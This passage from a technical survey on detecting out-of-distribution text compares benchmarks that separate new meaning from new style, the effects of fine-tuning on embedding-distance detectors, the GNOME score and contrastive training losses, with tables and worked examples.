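| Far | Yelp reviews | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| Far | IMDB film reviews | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| Distinct | texts in other languages | 0.951 | 0.996 |

Only the headlines from other categories come close to isolating meaning. They share a source with the familiar headlines and have almost the same average length (9.8 words against 10.0). They are the hardest to detect for both scores. The tweets are in the same "near" group, but nearest-neighbour distance detects them much better, probably because of their style. The group average would be 0.865, which doesn't represent either result.

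Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by shuffling all the words in a category among its headlines, keeping each headline's length. When the words came from familiar categories, the AUROC was 0.676 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.590 for confidence. With words from the other categories, the AUROCs rose to 0.887 and 0.805, respectively. The detectors responded much more to which words occurred than to whether the headline made sense.

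The second kind of test separates semantic from background shift. The semantic shift test uses three broad subjects from 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics and sports). A model is trained on one subject at a time, and the other two count as unfamiliar. The background shift test does the same with IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp reviews. Each test gives six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, and the table averages their AUROCs. The energy score combines a classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one number, and ViM combines those outputs with the embedding.

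| Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ViM | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Here new meanings are easier to detect than new styles, even with nearest-neighbour distance. Fine-tuning may be part of the reason. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, it made new news categories easier to detect and a change of film-review dataset harder to detect. The distance between the classes probably matters too. Computers, politics and sports are broad subjects with little shared vocabulary, and people wrote about them in separate discussion groups. The same score with the same encoder reached at least 0.953 on every newsgroup pair but only 0.801 on new headline categories. The headlines are also about 20 times shorter than the newsgroup messages, so any detector has less text to use.

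The newsgroup texts are not matched for length. Messages about politics average 407 words, compared with 219 for computers and 224 for sports. But length cannot be the main reason for the high scores, because nearest-neighbour distance still reached 0.957 and 0.976 on the two pairs that combine computers and sports.

### One held-out class per dataset

*NLP-ADBench* covers more datasets but holds out only one class from each. It compares 19 methods on tests made from eight classification datasets. It fits each method to 70% of the familiar texts and tests it on the rest together with the held-out class, which is cut to less than 10% of the collection. Sixteen of the methods apply an ordinary anomaly detector to embeddings from BERT or from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The table shows one such detector, LUNAR, which uses a neural network to learn from the distances between a text and its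 neighbours.

| Dataset | Held-out class | LUNAR with BERT | LUNAR with OpenAI | Best of 19 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World | 0.769 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | Entertainment | 0.926 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| N24News | Food | 0.628 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Emotion | Fear | 0.519 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Film reviews | Negative | 0.469 | 0.647 | 0.737 |
| Yelp reviews | Negative | 0.652 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
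| Emails | Spam | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.940 |

The film reviews come close to changing only the meaning, since positive and negative reviews share a website, a format and often a film. They are also the hardest dataset for the best method. Spam is a weaker test of meaning because it also differs from ordinary messages in length and layout. DATE, a method that learns to recognise replaced words, did best on both spam datasets, and the *NLP-ADBench* paper attributes its success on text messages to visible oddities such as numbers, unusual formatting and urgent phrases.

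The gain from newer embeddings is large and appears on all eight datasets. But each dataset has only one held-out class, so it is unclear how much the results depend on which class was chosen. The AG News figure might be quite different with Sports held out, and the current figure is hard to interpret because World and Business overlap. Each result is an average of three runs, yet LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings has an AUROC of 0.923 on AG News in the main table and 0.907 in a later one. The main table also probably has a copying error, because one method has the same AUROC to four decimals with BERT and OpenAI embeddings on the email data, and again on the emotion data.

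Xiao and Fan's benchmark partly addresses the single-class problem. It has 14 tests drawn from eight datasets, and several of the tests use the same procedure on different classes from DBPedia.

### Edits, added text and rewriting

Other designs change existing texts instead of dividing them by class. This gives more control, but each introduces a new difference between the groups:

| Design | What it keeps constant | What it leaves uncontrolled |
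|---|---|---|
| Random held-out classes | source | near-duplicates on opposite sides; varying difficulty |
| Related held-out classes | source and broad subject | unclear boundaries between labels |
| Whole branches of a hierarchy | source | writers, length and format of each branch |
| Minimal human edits | most of the wording | no new class; unusual combinations of words |
| Added background text | the part that carries the label | total length; an unnatural mixture |
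| Rewriting by a language model | the content, if the rewrite is accurate | traces of the rewriting; changed facts; length |

Neither the minimal edits nor the added text in Arora and colleagues' experiments produces a new class.

Rewriting texts with a language model seems more promising, because the model could put stories on old and new subjects into one style. It could also restate a familiar text in a new style. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used the second method to build a test of 83,263 items from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning passages. Each item contains an original text, a rewrite that should preserve every fact, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium replaced by beryllium.

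An embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of the test items. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copy and 0.827 for the rewrite. A large change of style therefore almost always affected this model's embeddings more than a small change of fact. The same may not hold for a change of subject, which alters far more than one word.

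Length also contributes to the result. The rewrites average 574 words and the originals 116; the instructions allowed a text at most five times as long. The rewrite's similarity was 0.119 lower than the near-copy's in the quarter of items that expanded least, and 0.217 lower in the quarter that expanded most. About 17% of the rewrites were too long for the embedding model, which cut off the end and perhaps some of the facts with it. Adeola also had to standardise the formatting, because the language model had often removed line breaks from the original abstracts.

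A subtler problem is that the rewrites may share a style of their own. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, found strong signs of this in a search benchmark whose correct answers are mathematics problems rewritten by a language model. A search model trained on pairs constructed by a computer-algebra program ranked the correct answer first for 17.1% of queries. When they replaced the matching half of each pair with a language model's rewrite, written under a prompt unrelated to the benchmark, this rose to 46.9%. Paraphrases made by machine translation into another language and back added less than two points. On problems that human publishers had printed twice, both trained models did worse than the untrained one, so much of the gain on the benchmark seems to come from learning what a language model's rewrites look like.

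If a researcher rewrites only the familiar or only the unfamiliar texts, the detector could flag the rewriting instead of the new meaning. Rewriting both groups, and the texts used to fit the detector, is better, but it may not remove existing differences. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could still tell which model had written a text almost as well after another model had paraphrased or translated it. Summarising made this harder, but a summary also leaves out content.

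Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, provide evidence in both directions. They used four versions of each of 1,800 human texts: the original, a text written directly by a language model, a rewrite of the original, and a rewrite of the machine's text by the same model. They set detectors of machine-written text to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The table gives the share of texts that two of these detectors flagged.

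| Detector | Written by a model | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Existing detectors miss most rewritten human texts, so the traces of rewriting are not always obvious. But rewriting still left human and machine texts far apart. A researcher who rewrites two groups of texts with the same language model therefore can't assume that their styles now match, and has to repeat the surface checks on the rewrites.

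Rewriting can also change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models' revisions moved the embeddings of essays further than human revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Some of that movement may be style, since embeddings reflect both style and meaning, but a researcher who wants to keep meaning constant still needs people to compare at least a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

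### Crossing meaning with style

Even a well-matched split answers only half of the question, because it doesn't tell whether the detector also reacts to style. For that, a test needs four groups of texts:

| | Known style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Known meaning** | news stories about politics | tweets about politics |
| **New meaning** | news stories about archaeology | tweets about archaeology |

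The politics stories must be ones the classifier did not see in training. They serve as the familiar group, and each other group is compared with them separately.

Two invented detectors show why the separate comparisons matter. Suppose both give familiar texts scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A new meaning adds 0.3 to detector A's score, and a new style adds 2.7. For detector B, a new meaning adds 1.5 and a new style adds 0.7. If all the distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, the AUROC for separating two groups whose means differ by $\Delta$ is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

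| Comparison | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| New meaning, known style | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Known meaning, new style | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| New meaning, new style | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Average of the three | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A is slightly better on average, and it is also better in the third row, which corresponds to a typical cross-dataset pair. Only the first row shows that A is close to guessing when an archaeology story appears in the usual news style. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts, A would accept 91% of those stories and B would accept 56%.

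The four groups also allow a comparison between the two sets of tweets. In this example, the AUROCs are the same as in the first row (0.58 for A and 0.86 for B) because the effects of meaning and style are additive. With real texts, the AUROCs could be lower if the tweets are so far from the training data that the detector gives them all similarly extreme scores. The detector would then detect new subjects in news stories but not in tweets.

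Image researchers already use this kind of design. Hsu and colleagues crossed classes with visual styles in DomainNet. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes further by applying matching style changes to known and new classes, so that a detector can't identify the new classes by style alone.

Baran and colleagues' text data nearly fill the table. They include headlines from known and other categories, and tweets labelled by topic. Sorting the tweets into known and new topics would complete the table, although there are only 3,184 tweets. When no labels exist, a topic model, which estimates a text's subjects from its words, can help. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) used one to pick the texts most and least related to a subject within each genre.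 These extremes are safe choices, but they leave out the many texts that touch on a subject in passing.

### What matching costs

Each matching criterion removes texts. If matching on length, outlet, date and format each keeps 60% of the texts, and the losses are independent, only 13% remain. Matching on length alone left Saghir's spam comparison with 59 texts per class. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on groups of that size has a 95% range of about ±0.08, compared with ±0.025 for groups of 600. A test with 59 texts per class could easily rank two detectors in the wrong order.

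Matching also changes which texts the result applies to. Stories about food may include many recipes, and a list of ingredients is part of what defines a recipe. If the familiar stories contain no lists, matching on format removes the recipes and leaves restaurant news and interviews with chefs. A detector's score on those texts is weak evidence of how it would treat the recipes that users might send.

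Removing ambiguous classes narrows a test in the same way. *ImageNet-OOD* excludes every new class of organism because the label hierarchy is inconsistent for living things, so it can't measure how well a detector recognises an unfamiliar animal or plant. In AG News, dropping World would solve the overlap with Business but leave only three classes, and holding out one of them would leave just two familiar classes to train on.

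## What fine-tuning on class labels gains and loses

A test that varies meaning and style separately can also show how training affects a detector. Uppaal and colleagues' experiments suggested that fine-tuning on class labels makes new classes easier to detect and new styles harder, but they included only one clean pair of datasets for each kind of shift.

### How cross-entropy moves an embedding

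Suppose a linear layer turns an embedding $z$ into class probabilities $p_k$, using one weight vector $w_k$ per class. For a text with the correct label $y$, the change in $z$ that lowers the cross-entropy loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(w_y - w_k).$$

Training therefore pushes the text toward its own class and away from every class to which the classifier still gives some probability. With five news topics, these differences span at most four of the 768 directions in RoBERTa's embedding space. With positive and negative reviews, they span only one. (Many implementations insert a further layer, so the directions vary somewhat from text to text.)

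Nothing in the formula preserves the remaining directions. If style doesn't help predict the topic, the loss is the same whether or not the embedding keeps information about style. But all features depend on the same encoder weights, so an update that separates the topics can also change the style features. Suppressing a style feature that interferes with the prediction also lowers the loss.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured the effect on classes by grouping embeddings into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. For a set of questions in 50 classes, the pre-trained BERT needed 162 clusters and the fine-tuned one only 51. On four word-level tasks, where one cluster per label was enough, fine-tuning increased the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour. The clusters largely kept their positions relative to each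 other. These results cover only the known labels and don't show what happens to features unrelated to them.

The archaeology story and the election tweet from the first section show why fine-tuning affects the detection of the two shifts differently. The tweet contains strong evidence that its topic is politics, so a fine-tuned encoder will probably place it among the political stories despite its style. The archaeology story contains only weak evidence for several topics, so it may fall in the gaps that fine-tuning has opened between them.

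A new class's embeddings aren't always separate from those of the training classes. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. They also looked for the directions that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar dataset. Restricting the distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the same directions worked worse on other unfamiliar datasets. Fine-tuning on labels also favours some directions over others before the unfamiliar text is known, so a gain on one shift can easily come with a loss on another.

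### Eight pairs before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the two shifts on text. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa for five passes over the labelled familiar data, kept the checkpoint that did best on validation texts, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For background shift, they used the four film-review and toxicity pairs described earlier. For semantic shift, they held out classes from two news collections and used the unsupported requests in ROSTD and CLINC150. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

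| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Shift | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | background | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | background | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| News Category, 5 classes | other classes | semantic | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AG News, 4 classes | other classes | semantic | 87.6% | 64.1% |
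| ROSTD | unsupported requests | semantic | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 | unsupported requests | semantic | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on every background pair and better on every semantic pair. The largest losses were on the film-review pairs, where text length reveals which dataset a text comes from, but the result holds without them. On the two toxicity pairs alone, the average still worsened, rising from 59% to 92%.

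After fine-tuning, results on the film-review pair depend heavily on which dataset the encoder was trained on. An encoder trained on short SST-2 snippets accepts 91% of the IMDB reviews as familiar, while one trained on IMDB accepts 48% of the snippets. Snippets contain less evidence of sentiment, so more of them probably fall between the two known classes.

The gain on semantic shift is also uneven. After fine-tuning, the detector accepts as familiar about 7% of the unsupported requests in ROSTD but 61% of the stories from new news classes. ROSTD was already the easiest semantic dataset for the pre-trained encoder, perhaps because its unfamiliar requests also differ in style.

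The averages for other scores show the same pattern:

| Score | Background FPR95 | Semantic FPR95 | All eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.8% | 93.4% | 79.6% |
| Confidence | 88.9% | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour, pre-trained | 28.7% | 63.9% | 46.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 32.8% | 56.9% |

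As in Arora and colleagues' experiments, perplexity does better than confidence on background shift and worse on semantic shift. But distance does better than either with the right encoder for the shift. Distance computed with the fine-tuned encoder also beats confidence on both kinds of shift, even though confidence comes from the same classifier. Confidence depends only on the classifier's final outputs, so the embedding evidently still contains useful information that those outputs lack.

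AUROC supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.933 to 0.723 on background shift and raised it from 0.742 to 0.885 on semantic shift. (The printed value of 3.41% for the fine-tuned distance on News Category must be a misprint for 83.41%, which the printed average requires.) The two measures conflict sharply for perplexity on one pair, with Jigsaw as familiar text and tweets as unfamiliar. Perplexity's AUROC there is 0.844, slightly above that of the pre-trained Mahalanobis distance, but it accepts 96.8% of the tweets at the usual threshold.

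Studies differ on how much fine-tuning weakens the detection of background shift. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, nearest-neighbour distance after fine-tuning scored AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.861 on the two film-review pairs, below the average of 0.92 that Baran and colleagues found on their six review pairs. Part of the difference may be because four of those six pairs included Yelp, whose reviews aren't limited to films.

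The trade-off also appears with other encoders. Fine-tuning BERT raised the average FPR95 for background shift from 60.6% to 85.1% and lowered it for semantic shift from 75.0% to 33.1%. With the larger RoBERTa, the background figure rose from 58.7% to 83.3% and the semantic figure fell from 83.6% to 34.6%. Before fine-tuning, both encoders were worse at detecting background shift than the smaller RoBERTa.

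### Probes for length and word order

Chen and colleagues argue that the loss occurs because fine-tuning destroys general features of language learned in pre-training. To test this, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen embeddings to check whether the embeddings contain a given property. One probe predicted a sentence's length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They ran both at successive checkpoints while RoBERTa was learning to classify SST-2. As RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 rose, both probes became less accurate, and so did the detection of IMDB as unfamiliar text.

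Three curves that move together during one kind of training are weak evidence of cause, because anything that changes steadily with the number of updates would correlate with the decline in detection. A loss of information about length could well explain the decline on this pair, but detection is unlikely to have relied on word order, since both datasets contain ordinary sentences with their words in the usual order. The word-order probe does suggest that general features are becoming harder to recover.

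Other probing studies confirm the decline and show that it depends on the task. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2's sentiment labels and then tried to detect swapped words from its first-position vector. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points in the upper layers and 2.4 in the lower ones. When they fine-tuned on CoLA, whose labels mark sentences as grammatical or not, accuracy in the upper layers rose by 5.4 points. Swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so fine-tuning on CoLA trains the encoder to represent word order in a way that fine-tuning on sentiment doesn't.

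How much information a model loses in fine-tuning also depends on the number of updates. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on different amounts of data. Before fine-tuning, a probe on the last layer detected swapped words with 83.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 19.5 points after fine-tuning on all 393,000 inference pairs in MNLI, but by only 3.1 points after fine-tuning on 1,000 of them. When they gave each model the same number of updates, the amount of data made a difference of less than 3 points.

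Stopping early, as Uppaal and colleagues recommended, should therefore preserve more, but a few thousand updates can be enough to make a detector miss a background shift. Chen and colleagues' version of SST-2 has only 6,920 training texts. After five passes in batches of 16, or about 2,200 updates, the detector accepted nearly all the IMDB reviews as familiar.

When a probe becomes less accurate after fine-tuning, the information may still be present but no longer linearly separable, according to Mosbach and colleagues. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on another task with a similar amount of data could restore the lost accuracy. This is consistent with the information still being present but harder to extract, although the second task could also have taught the encoder the same features again.

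Mahalanobis distance narrows down the possible explanations. If fine-tuning only stretched the label directions and shrank the others, it would be equivalent to multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$. The distance would then stay exactly the same:

$$(Az-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

For example, a style displacement of 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25 to the distance. If fine-tuning halves both numbers, it still adds 25. If only the displacement shrinks, to 0.1, it adds 1. Fine-tuning must therefore have reduced the difference between the two styles relative to the variation among familiar texts. Nearest-neighbour distance does not correct for stretching, yet its average background FPR95 after fine-tuning is also 81.0%.

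Even a perfect probe would not guarantee good detection, because distance can rank two groups in the wrong order even when a classifier trained on labels separates them. Saghir found this with hateful tweets.

### Training methods that change the encoder less

If fine-tuning harms background detection by changing general features, methods that protect those features should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods: RecAdam, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting; a learning rate ten times as high for the classification layer; and linear probing before fine-tuning. The last method, which comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), trains only the classification layer while the encoder is frozen, then fine-tunes the whole model.

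The gradient above shows why this order can help. A new classification layer starts with random weights, so the first updates push embeddings in directions mostly unrelated to the classes. If the layer has already learned to classify, its errors are smaller and its weight vectors point in more useful directions, so the encoder needs to change less. Kumar and colleagues developed the method to improve accuracy on shifted data and did not study detection.

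| Training | Background FPR95 | Semantic FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained encoder) | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Higher learning rate for the classification layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Linear probing before fine-tuning | 60.3% | 41.6% |

Linear probing before fine-tuning recovers about two fifths of the background detection lost to fine-tuning alone, but loses about a fifth of the semantic gain. This is better evidence for the causal explanation than the probes are, because Chen and colleagues changed the training and saw the predicted result. It shows that the loss depends on how one fine-tunes and isn't an unavoidable result of learning the classes. The higher learning rate slightly improved both kinds of detection.

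The experiment doesn't show which features were responsible. Chen and colleagues report no probe accuracies for the three modified models, so it is unclear whether the best one kept more information about length or word order than the others. A method that keeps the encoder closer to its original state protects all features at once. A more direct test would remove only the length information from pre-trained embeddings and measure how much detection of background shift falls.

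### A better embedding without training on labels

The pre-trained encoder's poor results on new classes are partly due to the choice of embedding. The figures so far use the vector at the first position of the text. Mosbach and colleagues explain RoBERTa's weak results on one of their probes by noting that its pre-training includes no task that requires this vector to summarise the sentence. Chen and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of all tokens, either in the last layer or in the first and last layers together.

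| Pre-trained embedding | Background FPR95 | Semantic FPR95 | All eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position, last layer | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Token average, last layer | 36.1% | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| Token average, first and last layers | 36.0% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

Averaging over both layers lowers the semantic FPR95 by 23 points, compared with 37 for fine-tuning, and raises it by only 6 points on background shift. So more than half of fine-tuning's apparent gain was available without training the encoder on labels, although the distance formula still uses them to find the class centres. The first layer is closest to the individual words, and words such as "tomb" or "refund" may identify a new subject.

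This weakens the claim that pre-trained features suit background shift and fine-tuned features suit semantic shift. The pre-trained encoder contained more information about new classes than the distance computed from its first-position vector captured. But fine-tuning still detects new classes better than any of the three pre-trained embeddings, and it still has opposite effects on the two shifts whichever of the three is used.

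### GNOME

Since the two encoders fail on different shifts, Chen and colleagues combined them in a score called GNOME. It standardises each Mahalanobis distance and averages the results:

$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{MD}_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{\text{MD}_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on familiar validation texts. Fine-tuning has fitted the encoder to the training texts, so distances measured on them would probably be too small to represent new familiar texts. Zhou and Srikumar found that the arrangement of label clusters in test data matched the training data less closely after fine-tuning than before.

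Suppose the pre-trained distances of familiar validation texts have a mean of 770 and a standard deviation of 40, and their fine-tuned distances have a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 200. An election tweet has a pre-trained distance of 1,090 and a fine-tuned distance of 900.

1. The standardised pre-trained distance is (1,090 − 770)/40 = 8.
2. The standardised fine-tuned distance is (900 − 800)/200 = 0.5.
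3. Their average is 4.25, and the minus sign makes the score −4.25.
4. The engineer compares this with a threshold set on familiar texts. If the two standardised distances are independent and Gaussian, 95% of familiar texts have an average below about 1.16, so the detector flags the tweet.

Without standardising, the fine-tuned distance would dominate the average because its values vary five times as much. The tweet's raw average is 995, only just above a threshold of about 953.

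Now suppose an archaeology story has distances of 790 and 2,400. The standardised values are 0.5 and 8, and the average is again 4.25. GNOME gives a familiar topic in a new style and a new topic in a familiar style the same score, so no threshold would let an engineer answer the tweet and abstain on the archaeology story.

Keeping the two distances separate would preserve more information. Taking the larger standardised distance instead of the average would also record which encoder had raised the alarm, and it costs little in detection:

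| Detector | Background FPR95 | Semantic FPR95 | All eight pairs | Cross-task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained distance | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned distance | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% | 32.3% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 13.0% |
| GNOME without standardising | 44.0% | 33.3% | 38.7% | 20.5% |
| GNOME with the larger distance | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 14.0% |

The alarm would still be only a hint about the kind of shift, since each encoder responds somewhat to both.

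GNOME performs slightly worse than the better encoder on each kind of shift, because averaging weakens a signal that appears in only one distance. Under the same Gaussian assumption, suppose a shift raises one standardised distance by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. The first distance alone would accept 9% of the unfamiliar texts, but the average would accept 32%. If the shift raises both by 3, the average accepts less than 1%. This would explain why GNOME does best on the cross-task pairs, which take SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as familiar text and datasets for other tasks as unfamiliar, so that meaning and style both change. The 20 Newsgroups pairs provide little evidence for this, because the pre-trained distance alone already detected the unfamiliar texts almost perfectly.

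The results behind the overall figure of 36.5% vary widely. GNOME accepted less than 15% of the unfamiliar texts on four pairs and more than half on the other four. Its best result was 0.04%, on IMDB reviews with SST-2 as the familiar data, and its worst was 85.9%, on tweets with Jigsaw as the familiar data. On both news collections, it accepted over 63% of the stories from new classes.

GNOME's main drawback is that it needs a second forward pass. A deployed classifier already runs the fine-tuned encoder on each text, and GNOME also runs the original encoder, so both sets of weights have to stay available. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues used the second pass to run another RoBERTa fine-tuned with a different random seed, adding the two distances gave an FPR95 of 56.1% over the eight pairs, and using five such models lowered it only to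 55.4%.

Combining the embeddings before computing a distance worked much worse, raising the semantic FPR95 by about 20 points. GNOME also helps less when the pre-trained embedding is better. With the first-position vector, it lowered overall FPR95 by almost 14 points compared with the pre-trained distance alone. With averages over the first and last layers, it lowered it by only 5.9 points, from 41.8% to 35.9%.

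### Larger encoders without fine-tuning

A newer alternative is to use a larger pre-trained encoder without fine-tuning it. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests this with BERT and three sizes of Qwen3. The method averages the token vectors and fits one Gaussian to all the familiar texts together, so neither the encoder nor the distance uses class labels. The table gives AUROCs. In the second test, the familiar texts are SST reviews and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections.

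| Encoder | CLINC150, unsupported requests | SST, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Larger encoders detected the unsupported requests better, but none of them improved on BERT on the other collections. The choice of score mattered less with the largest model. Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings and measures the local shape of their distribution. On the SST test, it did much worse than Mahalanobis distance with the smallest Qwen3 (0.764 against 0.939) and about as well with the largest (0.949 against 0.951).

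They conclude that large unmodified encoders rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their text results support only part of this, because none of the fine-tuned encoders they compared was trained on class labels. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, with about 110 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.976 on CLINC150, compared with 0.903 for the largest Qwen3, although the two set-ups differ in more than the encoder. The SST test changes the subject as well as the source, so it is unclear how well these larger encoders would detect a change of style alone.

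## Contrastive losses and generated outliers

Cross-entropy trains an encoder only to separate the known classes, so any effect on detecting unfamiliar text is a by-product. Some researchers add a second loss that rearranges the embeddings of the known classes. Others add artificial texts as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones.

### Two ways to arrange the known classes

A contrastive loss compares the texts in a training batch with each other. Take a batch of $M$ texts, and for each text $i$ let $A(i)$ be all the others, $P(i)$ those of the same class and $N(i)$ those of other classes. With embeddings $z$ scaled to length 1, the supervised contrastive loss is

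$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch contains two political stories, A and B, and a sports story, C. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between A and B, and 0.5 between A and C. With $\tau = 0.3$, the term for A (before dividing by $M$) is $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.31. If training lowers the similarity between A and C to −0.4, the term falls to about 0.02, and pushing C further away barely reduces it further.

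Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, saw this as a weakness, because they wanted the classes as far apart as possible. They proposed a margin-based loss on the unscaled embeddings $h$, which have $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\left(\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\right)_+\right]$$

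The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch.

Suppose the three stories lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 3. A and B are the only same-class pair, so the margin is $\xi = 2^2 = 4$. The squared distance between A and C is 9, which exceeds the margin, but the squared distance between B and C is only 1. The same-class part of the loss adds 4 for A and 4 for B. The different-class part adds 3 for B and, averaged over two neighbours, 1.5 for C. The loss is 12.5/3, or about 4.2. If training moves A to 0.5 and B to 1, the margin shrinks to 0.25, C is well outside it, and the loss falls to 0.17.

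This loss also stops pushing classes apart past the margin, but it keeps pulling texts of the same class together until they coincide. It would even be zero if all three stories sat at the same point. Cross-entropy prevents this collapse, because the encoder trains on the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$ is one of the two contrastive losses.

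Neither formula contains a term for a class that is absent from training. Zhou, Liu and Chen treat each known class as a stand-in for unfamiliar text relative to the others, hoping that features that separate politics from sport will also separate archaeology from both. This may work when the new class differs in those features. It can't help the earlier flight assistant recognise a hotel request as new, because neither loss trains the encoder to represent the word "flight".

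### From other datasets to new classes

Zhou, Liu and Chen trained the larger RoBERTa for ten passes on each of four familiar datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, which contains questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected. The unfamiliar texts came from whichever of these datasets were for other tasks, as well as from two inference datasets and two translation datasets. They never paired SST-2 with IMDB, because both have the same labels. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the four familiar datasets and five training runs. Cosine similarity here means similarity to the closest familiar validation text.

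| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |

The supervised contrastive loss worsened the average for every score, whereas the margin loss improved it for every score and changed classification accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The form of the loss seems to matter more than the choice of distance, since the margin loss still reached 3.0% with cosine distance.

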